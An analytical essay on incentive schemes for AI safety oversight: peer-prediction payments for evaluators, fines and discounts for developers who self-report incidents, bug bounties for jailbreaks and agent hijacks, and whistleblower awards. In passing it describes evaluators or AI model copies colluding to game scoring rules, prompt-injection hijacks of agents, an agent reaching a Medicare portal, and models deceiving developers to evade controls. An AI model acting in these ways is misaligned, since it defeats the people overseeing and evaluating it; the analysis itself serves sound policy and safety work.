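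Evaluators can also create a correlation by copying the same source. Suppose a public benchmark comes with an automatic grader that flags half of all harmful outputs and a sixth of harmless ones, or 20% of all outputs. Two evaluators that copy its verdicts score 0.32, almost three times the honest score. If everyone else copies the grader, a lone honest evaluator scores only 0.048. Shnayder and colleagues describe the same danger in education, where students could grade essays by their length. Honest grading is safe if its expected score is higher than that of any such shortcut.

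Evaluators can copy a public source without communicating, but they can earn even more if they communicate. If two of them agree to label an output "harmful" whenever it has an odd number of words, they score about 0.5, the highest average possible. A payer without a prior for roughly how many outputs are harmful can't tell whether flagging half of them is suspicious.

Dasgupta and Ghosh rule out collusion by assuming that evaluators don't know who their partners are. Such anonymity is hard to arrange when only a few hundred people specialise in the safety of the most capable models. Copies of one AI model used as evaluators might coordinate without communicating, since they could independently settle on the same arbitrary rule.

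The determinant method has a further weakness when evaluators can read the whole batch before labelling it. Its guarantee assumes that each evaluator applies one rule to every output separately. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, shows that without this assumption honesty is still an equilibrium but no longer a dominant strategy. In his example, the two kinds of output are equally likely and two evaluators always agree on which kind they see. Honest labels for four outputs earn 1/4 on average, while labels that alternate in an agreed order earn 1 every time. Showing each evaluator the outputs in a different random order would prevent this, but evaluators could still coordinate using a rule based on the number of words.

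### The evaluator that finds what others missed

An outside evaluator is perhaps most valuable when it finds a danger that nobody else has noticed, but peer prediction can penalise it for reporting one. Suppose an evaluator discovers that an innocent-looking output contains a working attack. It knows that its partner will treat the output like any harmless one and flag it only 10% of the time. Since the partner flags 18% of all outputs, the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule gives a report of "harmful" an expected score of 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08, and a report of "harmless" an expected score of 0.90 − 0.82 = +0.08. At $434 a point, the evaluator can expect to earn about $69 less if it reports honestly.

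This is consistent with the theorems, which assume that an evaluator learns nothing about an output beyond the label it would honestly give, so seeing harm always makes it more likely that the partner sees harm too. The theorems don't cover an evaluator that knows why others will miss a danger.

The payer could send every disputed output to a panel for thorough study, and pay a separate reward if the panel upholds a lone "harmful" label. But honest evaluators in the example disagree on 18% of outputs, so the panel would have many outputs to study.

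### Spot checks against known answers

A payer can also mix in some outputs whose correct labels it already has. Liu and Miao describe reCAPTCHA, a website test that worked this way. Users had to type two distorted words, one of which had a known answer. If they got that word right, the system accepted their reading of the other. The method transcribed over 440 million words from scanned documents with more than 99% accuracy.

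The known outputs should include a larger share of harmful ones than a typical sample would. If 10% of them were harmful, an evaluator that always said "harmless" would be right 90% of the time, as often as an honest one. If half are harmful, the honest evaluator is still right 90% of the time, but the one that always says "harmless" is right only 50% of the time. If one output in every twenty is known, the payer then has to offer $2,500 for each correct label on a known output to make $50 of careful reading per output worthwhile.

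Adding peer prediction to these checks can weaken them. At $434 a point, two evaluators that use the odd-number rule each earn $217 per output in peer-prediction payments without reading it. For honesty to pay better than the rule, the reward for a correct label on a known output would have to rise from $2,500 to about $10,900. A 2016 working paper by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, subtitled *Peer Prediction Makes Things Worse* and cited by Shnayder and colleagues, recommends random checks instead as a way to encourage effort when evaluators can coordinate on something other than the intended judgement.

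Dasgupta and Ghosh object that checking enough outputs to motivate evaluators wastes much effort, and they show that a few trusted evaluators can help instead. If every output has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted evaluator who labels it honestly, careful and honest work is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the payer doesn't know who the trusted evaluators are. But the evaluators in their model can't coordinate on word counts or a public grader.

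For AI safety, the tightest constraint may be the supply of known answers. Establishing whether an output helps an attacker could take a controlled trial in which people attempt the task. Evaluators may learn to recognise outputs with known answers if the payer reuses them. The payer can also plant only dangers it already understands, so an evaluator that detects all of them may still miss a new one.

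## Fines and discounts for developers who report their own incidents

Evaluators can't test for a danger that nobody has thought of, so some failures appear only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports reporting systems for such failures because even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent all of them. The developer is often the first to know about an incident, from its own logs or a customer's complaint. A fine for incidents gives the developer a reason to prevent them, but also a reason to hide the ones that happen.

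### A discount when the detection probability is known

Suppose an unreported incident has a probability *p* of being discovered anyway, in which case its developer pays a fine *F*. Not reporting then costs the developer *pF* on average. If the regulator charges a lower fine *r* for reported incidents, a developer that cares only about its average cost will report whenever *r* is less than *pF*.

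With a fine of $50 million and a detection probability of 20%, a developer that hides an incident pays $10 million on average. A fine of $9.9 million for reporting therefore gives it a reason to report. Deterrence barely changes, because the developer would now spend up to $9.9 million to prevent an incident instead of up to $10 million. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two gains from such a scheme. The authority doesn't have to detect offenders who report, and those offenders face a certain penalty instead of a gamble, which benefits them if they dislike risk.

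The first gain can be large. Suppose a regulator sees 100 break-ins that involved AI models but doesn't know whose models they were. Each investigation costs $1 million, and 20 of them identify the developer, so the regulator spends $100 million and collects $1 billion in fines. With the discount, all 100 developers report, and the regulator collects $990 million and investigates nothing. It must still be ready to investigate any break-in that nobody reports, because otherwise developers could avoid the fine by not reporting. The saving is smaller when the harm itself is hidden, because the regulator then has to keep inspecting all developers, whether or not they have anything to report, so that those who hide incidents still risk being caught.

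Early reports can also limit the damage, as Feess and Sarel (2021) note in *Optimal Fine Reductions for Self-Reporting*. For AI, this may matter more than the savings on investigations, because thousands of other companies may be running the same model.

### When developers face different, unknown probabilities

An incident at a public chatbot with millions of users is much more likely to be discovered than one inside a developer's own research systems. Suppose the probability *p* that an unreported incident is discovered lies between 5% and 40%, and each developer knows its own *p* but the regulator knows only the range. With a fine of $50 million, a developer that doesn't report an incident would pay between $2.5 million and $20 million on average, depending on its *p*.

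A developer reports and pays *r* if its *p* is above *r*/*F*. Otherwise it stays silent and expects to pay *pF*. Its expected penalty is therefore the smaller of *r* and *pF*. The table shows these penalties in millions of dollars, with an asterisk where the developer reports.

| Reporting fine | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 20% | *p* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
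| Just under $2.5 million | 2.5* | 2.5* | 2.5* | 2.5* |
| Just under $5 million | 2.5 | 5* | 5* | 5* |
| Just under $10 million | 2.5 | 5 | 10* | 10* |
| Just under $20 million | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 20* |

A reporting fine just under $2.5 million gets every developer to report, but it deters them only as much as a 5% chance of detection would. A fine just under $20 million preserves deterrence but gets reports only from developers that were almost certain to have the highest detection probability. The regulator has to give up some reports or some deterrence, whatever reporting fine *r* it sets.

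A percentage discount relies on the same guess about *p*, but less visibly. If developers who report pay 10% of the full fine, those with a detection probability above 10% will report, however large the fine is. If they pay a fixed sum instead, raising the full fine leads more developers to report. Similarly, *Heterogeneous Penalties and Private Information* (Marvao, 2014) finds in a model of price-fixing cartels that firms facing higher fines confess at a lower probability of conviction.

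The best scheme may leave some incidents unreported. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, shows that an optimal regime does not lead every violator to report, and that it can often do better by attracting those who are likely to be caught. Suppose each incident causes $10 million of harm and the fine for an unreported incident is $50 million. Without a discount for reporting, a developer with a 40% chance of being caught expects to pay $20 million, so it might spend $15 million to prevent $10 million of harm, or give up a useful product. If it can report the incident and pay $10 million instead, it no longer has a reason to do either. Developers with less than a 20% chance of being caught still stay silent, and their expected fine does not change. Friehe (2006), in *Fairness and self-reporting in optimal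 law enforcement*, describes Innes's result in these terms.

The regulator has to know the harm to apply this rule, but it doesn't need a prior over detection probabilities. The rule suits a regulator that mainly wants developers to take the right amount of care. It is less useful to one that wants to learn about new kinds of failure, because the incidents that stay hidden are the ones the regulator is least likely to discover in any other way.

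The discount can also weaken deterrence if developers learn their detection probability only after an incident. Suppose a developer thinks beforehand that *p* is equally likely to be 5% or 35%. Without a discount, it expects a penalty of $10 million. If the regulator offers a reporting fine of $9.9 million, the developer will stay silent when it learns that *p* is 5%, with an expected penalty of $2.5 million, and report when *p* is 35%. Its expected penalty before the incident falls to $6.2 million. Feess and Sarel describe this effect, in which offenders anticipate using the discount if the risk of being caught turns out higher than they thought.

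With a reporting fine of $17.4 million instead, the developer would still report in the second case, and its expected penalty would be almost $10 million. That fine is a much smaller discount than the average detection probability of 20% suggests. In *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, Feess and Walzl find that the best discount shrinks as detection probabilities vary more, if all probabilities in the range are equally likely. For other distributions, some effects increase the discount.

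### Making silence more expensive

A regulator can avoid the trade-off by raising the penalty for silence without raising the fine for reporting. Suppose it keeps the $50 million fine for the incident and adds a separate $350 million penalty for concealing it. A developer with a 5% detection probability, the lowest of any developer, would then pay $20 million on average if it stayed silent, so a reporting fine just under $20 million leads every developer to report. That fine deters each developer about as much as a 40% detection probability would with the $50 million fine alone. To set it, the regulator needs to know only the lowest value of *p*, not its distribution.

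Very large fines are usually poorly targeted when some offenders are more likely to be caught than others. Gary Becker argued in 1968 for raising fines and spending less on detection. *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals* (1993) concludes that the best fine may be below the maximum when an authority can't observe those differences before it starts to investigate. Without a reporting option, a developer with a 40% chance of detection would expect to lose $160 million under the $400 million total. With one, it can report the incident and pay $20 million instead. But a developer that doesn't know about its own incident can't report it, so it still risks the full penalty.

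Limited liability also restricts this remedy. If the developer owns only $100 million and *p* is 5%, silence costs it at most $5 million on average, however large the legal fine is.

Random audits raise the probability of detection. Suppose the regulator audits 30% of developers each year, and an audit finds a hidden incident half the time. Even an incident that would otherwise stay hidden then has a 15% chance of detection. At the original fine of $50 million, a reporting fine just under $7.5 million leads every developer to report. Audits therefore replace an unknown probability with one the regulator largely controls. With a reporting fine of $20 million, the total penalty for not reporting would have to be about $133 million, instead of $400 million without audits.

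The regulator still has to know how often its audits succeed. It could ask auditors to inspect developers that have already reported incidents, without telling the auditors what those incidents were. If the auditors found six of twelve reported incidents, the regulator could estimate a success rate of one half. This estimate would probably be too high, since developers may be better at hiding incidents they don't intend to report.

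Brundage and colleagues recommend audits after serious incidents, alongside periodic assessments and automated monitoring. These audits can discourage reporting, because a developer that hides an incident avoids them. If an audit costs the developer $3 million in staff time and delays, that cost works like an addition to the reporting fine.

Outside reports can also raise the lowest detection probabilities, but only if they come from people who see the incidents that are now most likely to stay hidden. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, recommend separate channels for the different groups that may know about an incident. In a European Commission poll that they cite, 81% of consumers who had reported problems with a product had told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% had told a government agency. Requiring service providers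 to pass on serious complaints could therefore reveal more than another government website. Customers can't report what happens inside a laboratory, so there the regulator would have to rely on audits and on insiders, whom it could also reward.

### Fines that fall on honest developers

So far, only developers that hide incidents have paid the higher fine. A regulator may also punish an honest developer by mistake, for instance if it wrongly concludes that the developer knew about an incident and kept quiet. This risk limits how large the fine for silence can be.

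Suppose a voluntary scheme is worth *V* to each member, perhaps through government contracts. A member with an incident can report it at a cost *r*, or hide it and pay *F* with probability *p*. An honest member pays *F* by mistake with probability *e*. The three options are worth:

- *V* − *r* − *eF* for joining and reporting
- *V* − *pF* for joining and hiding the incident
- 0 for staying out

Honesty beats concealment if (*p* − *e*)*F* is greater than *r*. It beats staying out if *eF* is less than *V* − *r*. The fine must therefore satisfy

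*r*/(*p* − *e*) < *F* < (*V* − *r*)/*e*.

Below the lower limit, members conceal incidents. Above the upper limit, honest developers leave. Suppose membership is worth $5 million, reporting costs $2 million, and the lowest detection probability is 5%:

| Chance of punishing an honest member | Smallest fine that prevents concealment | Largest fine that honest members accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 million | $300 million |
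| 2% | $67 million | $150 million |
| 3% | $100 million | $100 million |

At 3%, no fine achieves both goals. In general, a workable fine exists only if *e*/*p* is less than 1 − *r*/*V*, which is 60% in this example. By this test, halving the error rate helps as much as doubling the detection probability, since either change halves *e*/*p*. Increasing the value of membership also helps, but increasing the fine doesn't.

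The upper limit disappears if the law makes the scheme compulsory, unless honest developers then leave the market. Honest developers still pay when they are penalized by mistake. In the earlier example, with a reporting fine of $20 million and a lowest detection probability of 5%, a 1% error rate raises the required penalty for silence from $400 million to $500 million. An honest developer then loses an average of $5 million to wrongful penalties.

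Unclear definitions make such mistakes more likely. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has settled when an AI incident begins and ends, or whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. If a model gives the same dangerous answer to 200 people and each answer counts as an incident, a developer that reports the fault once might later face a penalty for hiding the other 199.

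Ambiguity can also protect developers that hide incidents. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies relied on the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

### The incentive not to look

A developer that never looks for incidents has none to report, so the discount has to compensate developers for looking as well as for reporting.

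Suppose monitoring costs *m* a year and finds an incident with probability *q*. A developer that monitors and reports expects to pay *m* + *qr*. One that doesn't monitor expects to pay *qpF*, if the regulator charges the full fine whether or not the developer knew. Monitoring pays only if

*r* < *pF* − *m*/*q*.

If monitoring costs $1 million a year and finds an incident once every four years, *m*/*q* is $4 million. With a fine of $50 million and a detection probability of 20%, the reporting fine must be below $6 million, rather than the $10 million limit that ignores monitoring costs. If the detection probability is 5%, removing the reporting fine is not enough, and the regulator would have to pay the developer $1.5 million for each report.

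A safe harbour is a rule that protects those who report from a penalty if they meet certain conditions. In this example, a safe harbour that removes the fine entirely makes monitoring worthwhile only for developers with a detection probability above 8%. If the regulator also charged a lower fine of $10 million to developers that hadn't known about their incidents, the threshold would rise to 40%, and no developer in the range would gain by monitoring. The lower fine can therefore cancel out the safe harbour's effect on the incentive to monitor. Developers have other reasons to monitor, such as fixing a fault before it drives customers away.

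The regulator could instead require developers to monitor for incidents and penalise those that don't, since an auditor can more easily check whether a developer keeps proper logs than whether it has had an incident. The duty would have to cover complaints and staff reports as well as automated monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

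Under a full safe harbour, a developer that reports a harmful incident pays no fine, so fines give it no financial reason to prevent the next one. The case for a safe harbour is much stronger for near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Wei and Heim report broad agreement in the safety literature that a company should not be punished for near misses it discloses itself. They also cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events, so a regulator could learn a great deal from them without weakening deterrence much.

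Protection from the regulator may not be enough to get developers to report, because a report can help victims sue. Suppose a developer pays no fine for reporting, but its report always leads to $15 million in damages. If it stays silent, it has a probability *p* of paying both the damages and the $50 million fine. It reports only if *p* is above 15/65, or about 23%. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes up a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate reports from liability under the EU AI Act, as in aviation, and to set up independent bodies to investigate incidents. For example, a law could stop courts from using the report as evidence but let victims sue on other evidence. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection, or "good faith" credits with regulators, for companies that disclose near misses. A credit is worth little to a company that doesn't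 expect to be fined. If a company sees a 10% chance of a later fine, a credit that would reduce that fine by $5 million is worth $500,000.

Wei and Heim conclude from other industries that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the threat of fines discourages the voluntary reports needed for learning. Separate systems could serve the two purposes. Trout and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure for severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database run by NIST, the US standards agency. Separating the systems would give developers a reason to describe a harmful incident as a near miss, so the regulator would have to define harm clearly and check some of the reports.

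### What happened with pollution, aircraft and cartels

The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy addresses companies' incentive to avoid looking for their own violations. Under the version adopted in 2000, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks can avoid the whole punitive part of its fine, while one that finds it in another way can avoid 75% of that part. The company must normally disclose the violation within 21 days and correct it within 60. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules, even if the company reported the violation itself.

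In a 2008 study of disclosures under this policy, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently been subject to enforcement, such as an inspection, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This fits the theory that a discount works best on those who expect to be caught. The disclosures therefore can't show how many violations occurred at facilities that nobody was inspecting.

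The best-known voluntary reporting system is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975, according to Wei and Heim. NASA runs it on behalf of the aviation regulator and has no power to punish airlines. NASA removes identifying details from reports, and the regulator can't use them for enforcement except in certain cases. Confidentiality and a trusted operator were evidently not enough for railways, where a similar system run by NASA attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, some of which later withdrew.

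The count of two million doesn't measure what share of aviation incidents the system captures, or how far it has improved safety. Wei and Heim also doubt that the model would transfer to AI. AI developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical information, and lack the labour unions that help run some other aviation programmes. Many aviation reports come from individual pilots and controllers, whose reasons for staying silent differ from those of a company about to release a product.

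Evidence that reporting changes behaviour is stronger for cybersecurity. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Companies may have become more careful because they could no longer expect to keep breaches quiet. However, these laws made reporting mandatory, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of discounts.

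Cartel leniency provides evidence on the effect of discounts for self-reporting. In the United States, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape criminal prosecution. The economist Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that this leniency had reduced the rate at which cartels formed by 59% and raised the rate at which the authorities detected them by 62%. Nobody can observe undetected cartels, so his figures depend on a model of how cartels form and break up.

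A cartel member also has a reason to confess quickly, because another member may confess first and take the immunity. The offer of leniency therefore makes each member more likely to be caught. An AI developer's rivals may not know about its incident, in which case it lacks this incentive.

### Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state agency. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by tampering with a model, stealing it or losing control of it. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January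 2027, uses the same definition.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the European Union's two sets of incident reporting rules. Providers and users of high-risk AI systems report to national authorities under Article 73 of the AI Act, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office under Article 55. The rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU definition of a serious incident focuses on harm that has happened and leaves out near misses.

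| Law | Deadline | Largest fine for failing to report | Discount for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | No set discount |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No set discount |
| EU, high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Depends on national penalty rules | Authorities consider whether the company notified them, but no fixed amount |
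| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No set discount |

SB 53 penalises developers for failing to report an incident, not for the incident itself, so the cost of reporting comes mainly from publicity, lawsuits and closer scrutiny. If the probability of detection is between 5% and 40%, a developer that stays silent and faces a $1 million penalty would pay $50,000 to $400,000 on average. If reporting would cost the developer more than that, the penalty alone won't make it report. For a company with billions in assets, the size of the penalty limits deterrence much more than limited liability does.

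The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models is far higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, so staying silent could cost it €30 million on average even with a 5% chance of detection. The actual fine might be much smaller, depending on the case. A discretionary discount is also hard to predict, and a company needs to know its rough size to weigh it against the risk of staying silent.

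### Deadlines and the Medicare case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, at least 72 days later. That is more than four times the longest fixed deadline in the table.

The comparison doesn't show that OpenAI would have broken any of these laws. They don't require a company to notify the Australian government, and a reporting deadline generally starts when the developer discovers an incident, not when it happens. If OpenAI found out late, better monitoring would have helped more than a shorter deadline. The access also might not have counted as an incident under SB 53 unless it led to death, injury or catastrophic harm, or the agent deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. If it didn't count, a stricter deadline wouldn't have required OpenAI to report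 it.

When a developer does know about an incident, a discount that stays the same over time gives it a reason to wait. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that the incident comes to light, the full fine is $50 million and the reporting fine is $9.9 million. Waiting a month before reporting adds about $2 million to the developer's expected cost. If the monthly chance is only 0.5%, it adds about $200,000, which a company might pay to avoid bad news around a product launch.

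A surcharge of $100,000 for each day of delay adds about $3 million a month, whatever the detection probability. The regulator would need the developer's logs to establish when the developer found the incident. If the reporting fine starts at $3 million, it reaches $10 million after 70 days, and a developer with a 20% detection probability gains nothing by reporting. To give developers a reason to report even after a long delay, the regulator would have to cap the fine below $10 million or raise the penalty for not reporting.

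## Rewards for insiders and outside researchers who report problems

Lower fines encourage developers to disclose what they know, but employees and outside researchers may find problems that a developer has missed or would rather hide. A payer can offer these people a bounty for each valid report, but it has to set the terms without knowing what share of the reports will be valid.

### Deposits and other filters

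Suppose a bounty pays *R* for a valid report. Each reporter also leaves a deposit *s*, which the payer returns if the report is valid and keeps if it isn't. A reporter who thinks the report has a probability *q* of being valid expects to gain

*qR* − (1 − *q*)*s*.

This is positive only if *q* is above *s*/(*R* + *s*), which is close to *s*/*R* when the deposit is small relative to the reward. With a reward of $10,000 and a deposit of $200, the cut-off is just under 2%.

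The effort of writing a report used to filter out guesses in a similar way. If a report took a day's work worth $400, someone interested only in money would have needed at least a 4% chance of earning $10,000 to write one. If an AI tool can produce the report for $1, that minimum falls to 0.01% without a deposit.

The deposit also protects the payer from the cost of checking invalid reports. If four people each spend half an hour checking a report, at $100 an hour, the check costs $200, which a $200 deposit would cover.

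| Share of reports that are valid | Cost per valid report, no deposit | Cost per valid report, $200 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $11,333 | $10,200 |
| 5% | $14,000 | $10,200 |
| 1% | $30,000 | $10,200 |

The payer needs to know what a check costs, but doesn't need a prior over the quality of reports. Entry costs play a similar role for developers in statistical contracts. But money doesn't help if the payer can't find more checkers, and at the 2% cut-off there could be about 50 invalid reports for each valid one. A $2,500 deposit would raise the cut-off to 20%.

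Deposits exclude people who can't afford them. A student with an even chance of being right would gain $4,900 on average by paying the $200 deposit and reporting, but only if they have $200 to risk. Reporters can also lose deposits over honest mistakes, so the payer should return the deposit when a report reveals a real but less serious fault. A payer that judges reports itself keeps both the reward and the deposit when it rejects a report, so reporters need someone independent to hear appeals.

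A reporter's reputation can replace a cash deposit. A researcher who earns $20,000 a year from a bounty platform risks about $1,700 if a bad report would mean losing access for a month. A newcomer has no such income to lose, and someone with a bad record can open a new account. The payer could prevent this by checking identities, but that would discourage employees who need to stay anonymous. The payer could also let people report without a deposit if they give up the reward.

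### How curl ended its bounty

The best-documented case of a bounty attracting invented reports is that of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The project began its bounty in April 2019 with HackerOne, which runs a platform for reporting vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, posted figures for the bounty's first six years. Of 520 reports, 78 (15%) identified real vulnerabilities and another 104 ordinary bugs. The project had marked only 11 as "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated text.

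The share of valid reports then fell. Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's reports had identified real vulnerabilities, and that each report occupied three or four people, sometimes for hours. Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the bounty would stop on 31 January. The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub.

Reports soon became less frequent, but on 12 February Stenberg thought it was too early to say why. Some slop had already reached the new inbox. GitHub's system also proved unsuitable, partly because the project couldn't publish invalid reports there. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

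The flood of invented reports did not return. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15–16% of reports were again identifying real vulnerabilities, although reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI use. In a later post, *The pressure*, Stenberg put the rate at more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 level.

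The return to HackerOne makes it unlikely that the change of platform stopped the invented reports. Better AI tools are a more plausible explanation, since they improved in the same months. But according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or of low quality. So better tools had not ended the problem everywhere. Removing the reward probably kept some guesses away from curl, but nobody tested this by running curl with and without a bounty at the same time.

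Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban*, studied how 67 open-source projects deal with AI-generated contributions. They cite curl as their clearest example of rewards that make bad-faith reports worthwhile. Of the 40 projects that relied mainly on special rules for AI-assisted work, half required evidence such as test logs or steps to reproduce a problem. The software company Nextcloud suspended its rewards in April 2026 and, according to Heise's *Due to AI*, accepts only reports that people have checked by hand and can support with screenshots. Such evidence makes reports easier to check, but AI tools are getting better at producing it.

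A bounty can also attract more valid reports than a project can handle. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts* quotes HackerOne as saying it paused a fund that rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software because AI had led to flaws being found faster than projects could fix them. One of those projects, Node.js, lost its only source of reward money but still accepts reports. It has also introduced a requirement based on Signal, HackerOne's measure of a reporter's record. Requiring a deposit or a good reputation can reduce speculative reports, but paying for repairs may be more useful than paying people to find more flaws.

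### What AI developers pay for

AI developers offer bounties for two main kinds of problem. One is a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. The other is a fault in a product built around a model, such as one that lets a hidden instruction on a web page make an AI agent send a user's private data to an attacker.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. OpenAI has run similar challenges, including the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July, OpenAI (2026) made its challenge permanent and doubled the main reward.

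In March, OpenAI launched a public programme for product faults that excludes ordinary jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's top reward in the table comes from a summary, Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and Google's comes from TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. According to the TechRadar article, Google's programme doesn't cover problems with the content of a model's output.

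| Programme | Highest reward | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | $35,000 | A new universal jailbreak for harmful biology questions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, autumn 2025 | $25,000 | The first single prompt that gets answers to all ten test questions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000 | The first single prompt that gets answers to all five test questions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak for the biology challenge |
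| OpenAI, product safety, March 2026 | $7,500 | For example, a hijack of an AI agent that works at least half the time |
| Google, AI products, 2025 | $30,000 | Security flaws and abuse risks in AI products |

A fixed set of questions makes a claim easier to check, although Anthropic still grades the answers at its sole discretion. OpenAI limits what it can owe by paying the full reward only for the first success, but this discourages researchers who suspect that someone else is ahead.

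In an early test of its classifiers, which are AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports that the 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. A public challenge in February 2025 drew 339 participants, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams shared $55,000. One team found a universal jailbreak and another found a borderline one. Anthropic then announced a programme for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with rewards of up to $25,000.

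An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of safety. If a single participant had won the $15,000 in the early test, the payout would have been at most $5 for each hour that all participants spent. A criminal group or a government might spend far more on the search.

Google's totals are larger but less specific to AI. Google (2026) reports paying over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025 across all its programmes. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company set up a separate AI programme that year, partly to clarify what qualifies. TechRadar puts rewards for faults in Google's AI products at over $430,000 in roughly the two years before that programme.

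Developers could also pay more for reports of more dangerous problems. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they can't get from existing tools, works for many tasks, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. Its score can therefore fall as public tools improve. Anthropic hasn't attached reward amounts to the scale.

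These programmes inform the developer much more than the public. Anthropic's participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to reveal a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it, while the curl project wants to publish every report once the report has been dealt with. These bounties also pay nothing to an employee who finds that the company skipped a safety test or misled a regulator.

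### A fixed award or a share of the penalty

Employees who report problems risk more than outside researchers do. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases where a named employee exposed the fraud, that employee said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

Under a 2010 law, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays informants 10–30% of the money that the authorities collect in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. Suppose an AI company employee would lose $3 million in future earnings by reporting. A 20% share of a $50 million fine is $10 million, so with a 40% chance of success the expected reward is $4 million, which is enough to cover the loss.

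Several studies of fraud suggest that rewarding informants works. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where a law against defrauding the government often entitles informants to a share of the money recovered, compared with 14% in other industries. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated in 2022 that the SEC whistleblower programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12–22% at the companies it affected most. However, health care differs from other industries in other ways, and researchers observe only the frauds that somebody discovers. The studies also concern financial fraud, which investigators can trace more easily than a dangerous ability in an AI model.

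The SEC also receives many tips because submitting one is free. It received about 25,000 in the 2024 financial year, and two people submitted over 14,000 of them.

Rewarding employees with a share of the penalty gives them little reason to report a danger early. Suppose an employee learns that the company has skipped tests on a new model, but no law required the tests and no harm has occurred. If the employee reports now, the company may run the tests, and there will be no fine to share. If the employee waits, there might be a 10% chance of an incident that leads to a $50 million fine, and a 50% chance of being the first to report it. A 20% share would then be worth $500,000 on average. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, but not below 10% of the fine, which would still be worth $250,000 on average.

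SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would pay at most $300,000. An employee who expected to lose $3 million by reporting would need another reason to do it, however dangerous the model was.

A fixed award can pay for a warning before anything goes wrong. If the authority offered $500,000 for evidence of a serious danger, the employee in the example would no longer gain by waiting. The authority would have to define serious danger and appoint people who can recognise it. It would also need to fund the award from a levy or a general budget, because there might be no fine to cover it.

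The authority doesn't know how much employees would lose by reporting, so setting the award is as hard as choosing a flat payment for an evaluation whose cost only the developer knows. The authority could offer a fixed award for early warnings plus a share of any penalty, but the share would have to be small enough that employees wouldn't profit by waiting to report.

### Reports that nobody can verify

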